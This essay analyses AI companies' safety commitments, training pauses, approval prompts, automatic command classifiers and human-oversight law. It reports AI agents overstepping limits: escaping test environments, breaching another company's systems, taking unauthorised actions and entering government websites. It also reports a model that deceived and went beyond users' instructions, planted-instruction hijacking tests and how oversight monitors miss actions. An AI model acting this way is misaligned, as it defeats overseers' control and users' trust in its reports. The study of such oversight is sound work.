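In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities, whatever other companies were doing. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left the later levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what they should require. The people who eventually wrote the strictest requirements would therefore be much closer to having to follow them.

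When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said it had hoped the policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and would encourage rivals to adopt something similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Competition for staff may have helped to spread such practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then became much more interested in the practice, he writes. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the erosion view does not readily explain why commercial rivals would copy a burdensome safeguard.

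Anthropic then revised the policy several times. Its published change log makes it possible to set the old terms beside the new ones.

| Version | Earlier term | Later term |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after three months of accumulated improvements to a model | Full tests after six months |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and a threshold | An informal estimate of what further progress would do |
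| 2.0, October 2024 | Stricter safeguards once a model can copy itself and adapt without help | More tests and faster preparation |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one | No such commitment |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard leaves out only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state |

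The listed relaxations came in moderate, documented steps, as did the increases in the greasing interval for the MD-80's jackscrew. But the list is selective. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research and required written reports on capabilities and safeguards. Some of the relaxations had sensible reasons. Testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and Anthropic had concluded that a model able to copy itself at the level first described wouldn't need ASL-3 safeguards. On the sceptical view, both are the kind of reason that justifies removing a safeguard, though in each case Anthropic was judging a change that benefited it.

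### Rivals enter the rules

In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* and described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Whether the company adopts them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because it reasons that one company's precautions do little for society if the others take none.

OpenAI followed in April with a revised *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

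These conditions make the exemption easier to see than an informal relaxation would be. But such clauses let one company's lapse spread. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model, a second company can lower its safeguards to slightly above the first developer's level, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits how large each reduction can be, but it doesn't limit how many reductions can follow.

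The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut model testing time for staff and outside groups from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a model's hidden dangerous capability, with the same chance of finding it on any day. By a rough calculation, they have about a 95% chance of finding it in six months, but only about 11% in one week. If automation makes them ten times as fast, their chance in one week rises to 69%. The tests could therefore have become much weaker even if OpenAI's defence is true. This is a case of hollowing out, because nobody had to change the gate's wording. Outsiders learned of the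 cut in testing time only because testers talked to a journalist.

### The gate that worked, and the standard that moved

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest case in these years of a gate that constrained a company in advance. Anthropic had described the requirement beforehand, and its staff developed better classifiers to meet it. The company activated the safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it acted as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

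It was also a fairly easy test, because Anthropic found that it could apply the safeguards on its own and at a reasonable cost. The gate changed how the company released the model, but the company didn't have to choose between keeping its rule and keeping its place in the market. The design view would predict success here, since a company has little reason to defeat a safeguard that lets it sell the product.

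Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect model weights against insiders acting for a government or sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill and access to steal them. According to the change log, the danger at this level came from many people using a model without its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the classifiers on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft, and few employees were capable of stealing a model.

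The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief could publish the weights, which would also give many people access to an unguarded model. The timing invites suspicion too, since Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. An innocent explanation is that people examine a requirement most closely when they are about to apply it. A change log can't show which explanation is right, because the same people would have written the same entry in either case.

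### Version 3.0 drops the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It kept its ASL-3 protections as a commitment that doesn't depend on what rivals do. For more dangerous capabilities, the new version separately lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

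Anthropic's own plan differs greatly from the recommendation for the industry at the highest threshold, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The recommendation calls for a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess the model's behaviour systematically, and publish reports for outside review. A company could do all of this, find that the argument for safety was weak, and still release the model.

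Anthropic would still delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model this capable, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It would then wait until it had a strong argument for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It would then wait until it could do the same.

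OpenAI's clause keeps its requirements in place until a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic promises a delay only once it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that companies often know little about one another's unreleased models. When that evidence is missing, OpenAI's written rule keeps the safeguard in force, while Anthropic's leaves the delay to the company's judgement.

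### Three reasons for the change

Anthropic said it restructured the policy because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the later requirements.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, that dangerous models always pass, and that 80% of harmless ones pass too. A model that fails is then safe, but a model that passes has only a 24% chance of being dangerous, up from 20% before the test. A longer trial in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

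A gate can still work when it's unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the safeguards to a model it couldn't clear, and it could have written that rule into the later levels. But the uncertainty ended the hope that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, because "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument to make to a competitor.

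Anthropic had expected governments to help with the later levels, but by its account the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. This put a company that paused at a greater disadvantage. It doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, and Anthropic still recommends them for the industry. The NIH, by contrast, relaxed the recombinant DNA rules because it came to believe that the hazard itself was smaller than biologists had feared.

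The strongest of the three reasons is that some requirements may be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic quotes a RAND report on protecting model weights, according to which security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, a company that reached the level requiring such security would have had to stop until it became possible. Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the later levels so loosely that anyone could meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. It openly repealed the promise instead, so critics could at least see what it had removed.

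### Would one company's pause have helped?

These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Version 3.0 argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

As an invented example, suppose two careless developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year and a careful one creates a 0.1% chance, for a total of about 2.1%. If the careful developer stops, the total falls only to 2%. If it persuades the other two to be equally careful, the total falls to 0.3%. On these figures, the careful developer reduces the risk far more by influencing its rivals than by stopping, so the argument depends on whether it can influence them.

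The result changes if the careful company's presence makes the others hurry. If competing with it raises each rival's risk from 1% to 1.1%, the total risk from all three is 2.3%, and the careful company would lower that total by 0.3 percentage points by stopping, instead of 0.1. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leading company can also pull others towards better practice. Nobody has measured either effect. The company that has to estimate them isn't a neutral judge, because it earns its revenue by staying in the race.

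Some of the four explanations fit this repeal better than others. Competitive pressure pushed in the direction the erosion view predicts, but Anthropic acted openly and all at once, whereas Rasmussen described small savings that nobody notices. The design view fits better. A promise to pause is easy to keep while a company is behind or its models are weak, and hardest to keep when the models are dangerous and rivals are close, which is when it is supposed to bind. The incentive to defeat it therefore grows with the need for it. The political view would predict blame for such a visible repeal, and blame did come, but it wasn't enough to prevent the change.

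### A model for selected customers

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping the pause, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale, citing a large increase in the model's ability to hack. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

The thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research, but not hacking itself. The company therefore seems to have made an ad hoc decision to restrict the model, in response to a danger its published gate did not test for. This favours using judgement, since a strict reading of the policy would have let the model through.

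Restraint also required Anthropic to give up less than a full stop would have, because the company could still work with important organisations. If it had released Mythos publicly and someone had used the model in a serious attack, anyone could have traced the attack back to Anthropic. On the political view, people in charge take care to avoid dangers so clearly traceable to them.

In June the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, too dangerous to release publicly. It argues that Fable could also pose national security risks if users can easily get past the safeguards. A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies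 to give the government new models 30 days before general release. If every company complied, this would add a waiting period that no competitor could shorten.

### Training stops after the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke out of their test environments. During an internal test, OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by a British government institute.

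These pauses followed the incidents, just as the shoe rule at American airports followed Richard Reid's attempted bombing. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. One widely read commentator, thought to be an OpenAI researcher, credited the letter for the pauses but asked for the next pause to come before an incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

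OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pause the work automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that period. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. Both work like interlocks, since the stop happens by default and a person has to act to undo it. However, they apply only to tasks already under way, and neither controls whether the company trains or releases the model.

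### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back.

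Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks it handles without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before. It still had new products to sell, so cancelling the upgrade was a smaller loss than giving up its only current model would have been.

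Customers would also have noticed this defect. An assistant that misreports its work and uses applications without permission is a worse product, whereas a model that could help a terrorist works perfectly well for everyone else. Commercial interest was therefore partly aligned with safety. The second pilot in an airliner is hard to remove for a similar reason, because that pilot also does useful work on every flight.

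OpenAI's April 2025 framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that improve themselves, but not for deception. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar", but in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined the relevant terms. He welcomed the decision but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

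The political circumstances probably mattered. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The previous week, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. If it had then released a model known to exceed its instructions and the model had caused an accident, the company would have had no excuse. Fear of blame and sincere concern would both have led to this decision, so the delay isn't evidence for one motive over the other. It does show that a company can hold back a model shortly before launch, when staff have already done the work and rivals are selling similar products.

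### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several forms of restraint together, and some news reports conflated them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a release, but the passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) describes a delay to pretraining, the initial stage of training. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend.

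*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. The company found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

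The pause on releases looks most like a working gate, because it withholds models from release until a particular safeguard is good enough. The training delay is based on a standard that Anthropic had, in Amodei's words, "recently decided" to require. Following a newly raised standard is a real constraint, but it is much closer to a decision made at the time than the 2023 promise was. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from the summer's pauses.

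A six-week delay is meaningful by Anthropic's own account of the race. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

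A commenter on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was a sacrifice and asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Amodei's account of staff changes also makes a pretence less likely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Such transfers would reduce the company's research even if the timing of the next training run had been convenient.

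Outsiders may be able to check more of this in future. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's only unilateral step was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. CyberScoop reports that by November the company had given access to evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. These evaluators can make a delay easier to verify, but they have no power to stop a company that starts training early.

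### What the share price measured

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, opened roughly 7% higher on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan. They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The rise is evidence that investors don't always punish restraint. They may have thought the delay would prevent a costly accident, please customers who worry about safety, or reduce the chance of harsher regulation. At the least, they didn't expect the delay to do enough damage to outweigh everything else they learned that day.

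The day's rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't measure the cost of the delay, because the price responded to all the news at once. If the delay had reduced the company's value by 2% while other news raised it by about 18%, the shares would have closed at almost the same price as they did. Over the weekend, rumours had circulated that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, although the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts dismissed them. More than half of the day's rise came after the market opened. Later that day, OpenAI's leaders also proposed limits on AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), and a delay costs less if competitors may slow down as well. The shares had also traded on only six earlier days, far too few to show how much their price moves without any particular cause.

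Even a perfect measure of investors' reaction would miss some of what a company gives up through restraint. Shareholders care about profit, so a company's shares could rise while it lost its technical lead or its influence over how others build AI. And if announcing restraint raises the share price, a company has a reason to announce it whether or not it sacrifices anything, and investors are poorly placed to tell whether it does.

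### Restraint from the front

The political view accounts for much of the restraint in 2026, when companies that had mainly risked blame for falling behind also began to risk it for moving too fast. By November, safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. CyberScoop reports that there was a backlash against AI in the midterm election, and that the new Democratic majority in the House of Representatives was expected to make regulation a priority.

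If the incidents caused the restraint, it could weaken as memory of them fades, just as fear of a shoe bomb did. The rule that airline passengers remove their shoes at security lasted almost nineteen years, but airlines weren't competing to drop it first. AI companies compete every few weeks, so their restraint could weaken sooner.

None of these decisions shows what a company would do if it were about to lose its place to a competitor. In November 2026 Anthropic was at the forefront of AI development, according to Lotz, and OpenAI had delayed the training of its own most powerful models in September. A leader whose main rival has also slowed down loses less by waiting than a company in second place. Version 3.0 accounts for this difference, since one of its two commitments to delay no longer applies once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

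Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei favours laws that would slow other companies too, including a waiting period before companies use new models for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this. Until such a law exists, a company that waits decides for itself how long. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

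## Whether human approval survives when AI agents do the work

After a company releases a model, much of the remaining checking falls to its users. An AI agent can also take actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which holds an action until the user allows it. A coding agent displays the command it is about to run, and a personal agent may ask before it sends an email or books a hotel. The pause protects users because the agent can't delete the wrong files while it waits for permission.

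### An hour a day of approvals

A developer who gets 200 approval prompts a day and needs 20 seconds to read each one properly would spend about 67 minutes a day on approvals, or more than five and a half hours in a five-day week. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so approvals would take up more than a quarter of that time.

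The burden of approval grows as agents improve. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day, someone would have to spend five and a half hours a day approving them, and the agent's work would stop at each prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

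### What users did with the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate isn't a failure in itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Some of these users surely just want a different plan, but even they must have read the one Claude showed them.

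Many users had stopped the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. These users had the same incentive to defeat the safeguard as a machine operator with an awkward guard, and they could often do it with one click.

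In the February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

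That may be true, but interruptions are weak evidence that anyone is watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more guidance. An interruption can also come too late, such as after the agent has sent an email.

### What replaced the prompts

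On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo the edits. For riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, an AI classifier decides whether the user's instructions cover the action. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems.

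The classifier makes a quick pass that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual approval.

Anthropic argues that this selective check protects better than a prompt that people click through. Its main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

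The testers were also more likely to miss the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They caught only six of those 116 commands, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Adding a human reviewer behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Developers guarding a company's customer records might read more carefully. The experiment compares the classifier with people who mostly approve commands without much reading, and Anthropic accepts that a careful reviewer could do better than the classifier. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly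 be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in the cases it missed, the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to tidy up a proposed change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An outside company tried to hijack the agent with planted instructions 720 times on each of several Claude models, and no attempt succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without the classifier, so the test is better evidence of the models' own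 resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

Anthropic did fairly well by the standards that the NIH's relaxation of its recombinant DNA rules suggested. It measured what the prompts were achieving before replacing them, started with an optional version, and let users switch back. But it was judging a change that benefits its own business, since users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. In October, it announced that the new default would extend to most of its Claude apps, although the published data covered only Claude Code, and an agent that handles email faces different dangers from one that edits code.

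### How many prompts have to go

Suppose the developer with 200 prompts a day is willing to spend ten minutes on them. At 20 seconds each, the developer can review 30, so the filter has to remove the other 85%. Removing prompts at random would let about 85% of the dangerous actions through unseen, so the filter has to remove only prompts for harmless actions.

The table uses Anthropic's published error rates to estimate what a filter would leave. It assumes that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an invented figure that gives the developer one dangerous action in a five-day week. It also assumes that a person sees everything the filter flags, although in practice Claude handles most blocks itself.

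| What the person sees | Prompts a week | Time a week | Harmless prompts for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes | 999 |
| Actions flagged by the quick pass | About 86 | 29 minutes | About 91 |
| Actions flagged after both passes | About 5 | Under 2 minutes | About 5 |

The quick pass removes about 91% of the prompts, which easily meets the ten-minute limit, but the person would still see around 90 false alarms for each real danger. Both passes together remove more than 99% of the prompts, and roughly one in six of those left involves a real danger, but 17% of dangerous actions never reach the person.

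Saving time may not be enough to restore attention. The testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before dozens of prompts could have tired them. They may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work. A person reviewing everything that the quick pass flagged would have to catch about 89% of the dangerous actions to match the automatic check. The testers caught far fewer, so removing 85% of prompts looks like a minimum. People probably need prompts to be rare and often justified, which would mean removing well over 90% of them.

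Another option is to require approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. If the same proportion applied to the developer's 200 actions, this rule would produce fewer than two prompts a day. But software would have to recognise an irreversible action before it happens, which is difficult.

### When AI writes the code and reviews it

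Code review applies separation of duties to software. One engineer writes a change, and another approves it before it becomes part of the shared program.

When an agent writes a change, the engineer who requested it may be the first person to read it. If the engineer submits it without reading it, the reviewer is its only human reader, although the record still shows two names. Reviewers also have more to read. If a team produces 25% more changes and spends the same total time reviewing them, each change gets 20% less time on average.

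Some companies have dropped human approval of the steps but kept a human check on the finished work. At Adobe, agents build and verify web pages, and engineers review the completed changes. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has people review the results in the morning. People seem to pay more attention to this kind of review than to approving steps, as the rejected plans suggest. But it can only catch harm that hasn't happened yet, such as a bug in the finished change, and not harm the agent did while working, such as deleting a database.

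AI tools can also do the reviewing, which removes the backlog but may make the review less independent. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors, and a reviewer would normally catch 90 of them. If 30 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it misses those 30 and catches 63 of the other 70, so 37 get through instead of 10. A rule that the writer may not approve its own work doesn't prevent this, because one copy of a model can review another copy that shares most of its misunderstandings.

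The design of Anthropic's classifier suggests a partial remedy. It receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve a command. Anthropic found that the classifier performed worse when it could also read Claude's messages and tool outputs. An AI code reviewer could likewise judge a change without reading the writer's explanation of why it is safe.

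When one agent delegates a task to another, the second treats the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task at the moment of delegation, when it can still compare the task with what the user requested. In a chain of agents, each approval may be correct given the instruction it was based on, even though no person approved the original step.

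### What Amazon confirmed

Amazon is the best-known company reported to have restored human sign-off after failures in 2026, but it has confirmed much less than some reports suggested. In December 2025, an outage affected a tool that customers of its cloud business, AWS, use to track spending. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon instead blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, but confirmed that it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't define a peer or say whether the rule covered access by agents.

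In March 2026, more than 22,000 people reported problems with Amazon's shopping site and app. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* described senior oversight as a new requirement. Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

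The company says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A person was already between the AI and the live system, and the error still got through. A second engineer's approval would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki was out of date.

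NDTV cites a Business Insider report, based on internal documents, of a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers would have to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule applies to all code, whether or not an engineer used AI. Because the rule lasts only 90 days, it doesn't show that a company will accept the extra delay for long. The peer-review requirement that Amazon confirmed at AWS is firmer evidence, although it restricts access to live systems and doesn't clearly require anyone to read AI-written code.

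### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The rule doesn't cover a phone that checks its owner's face. An organisation using remote identification may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*.

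The law's introductory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, justify the rule by citing the serious consequences of a wrong match. They also limit the work involved: one of the two people may be the system's operator, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it may be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. People need to verify only the matches they want to act on, which keeps the number of checks manageable. But two log entries don't show that either person compared the faces, just as two nurses' signatures don't show that both calculated the dose.

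EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country.

The rule has not yet taken effect. Amendments proposed in 2025 and adopted in July 2026 moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had wanted the start to depend on its confirmation that technical standards were ready. The Council and the European Parliament insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendments did not change the wording of the two-person rule.

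The law applies to AI systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private company could therefore keep using an old system without the two-person check as long as it avoids major design changes.

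Anthropic argues against laws that require people to approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in fewer interruptions, but its data on prompts support the point. Article 14(5) is narrower, and whether it works will depend partly on how regulators test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight is effective.

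One such experiment would mix known false matches in with the real ones, much as Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands. If a pair of reviewers caught 30 out of 30 planted errors, a regulator could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. A regulator who checked only the logs would also pass a pair who confirmed every match without looking.

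## Whether AI gates should be fixed or adjustable

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, critics asked what such a promise is worth if the company can withdraw it. Few argued that the company should have kept it in all circumstances. The company's defenders replied that a gate written years before anyone knows the facts will stop the wrong things, and that the company will then abandon it.

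### In defence of revisable promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, argues that companies don't know enough to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic already regretted some of its own. The AI commentator Mowshowitz reports this defence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but disagrees with much of it. He also quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who thinks tying precise thresholds to precise safeguards led the company to set the wrong priorities and distorted its incentives.

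Williams and Freund explain one such distortion in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached the next threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The new policy separates the finding from the consequence. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models, including internal ones that add significantly to the danger. Its experts can write that the risk is too high without forcing the company to pause. That makes it easier to be honest, but it also means the company doesn't have to act on an alarming report.

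Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise to pause, leave the promise in place but later use an escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, though the change worried them at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because a footnote had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version extended it to any case in which a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

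Older safeguards give some support to the case for adjustable gates. The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines stayed out of date because they had no revision procedure, and workers at Diablo Canyon followed the rules because they could get a bad one revised. But other people had a say in those revisions. Anthropic's staff could read drafts of the new policy for at least three months, according to Thomas, while outsiders had no formal chance to object before the board approved it.

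### What critics say a promise is for

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic admitted it would not keep its promise, but concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". The old policy was enforced only by the anger people would feel if the company broke it. Karnofsky sees that anger as another reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz answers that without that anger, a company has much less reason to spend heavily on precautions.

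Other people had also acted on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that staff used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas concedes that the early statements sounded more ironclad than they should have and that the policy played some part in recruitment. He disputes the point about regulation, saying the policy was meant to show lawmakers a working model. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a weak promise can do harm by taking the place of a stronger rule, but nobody can say what governments would otherwise have done.

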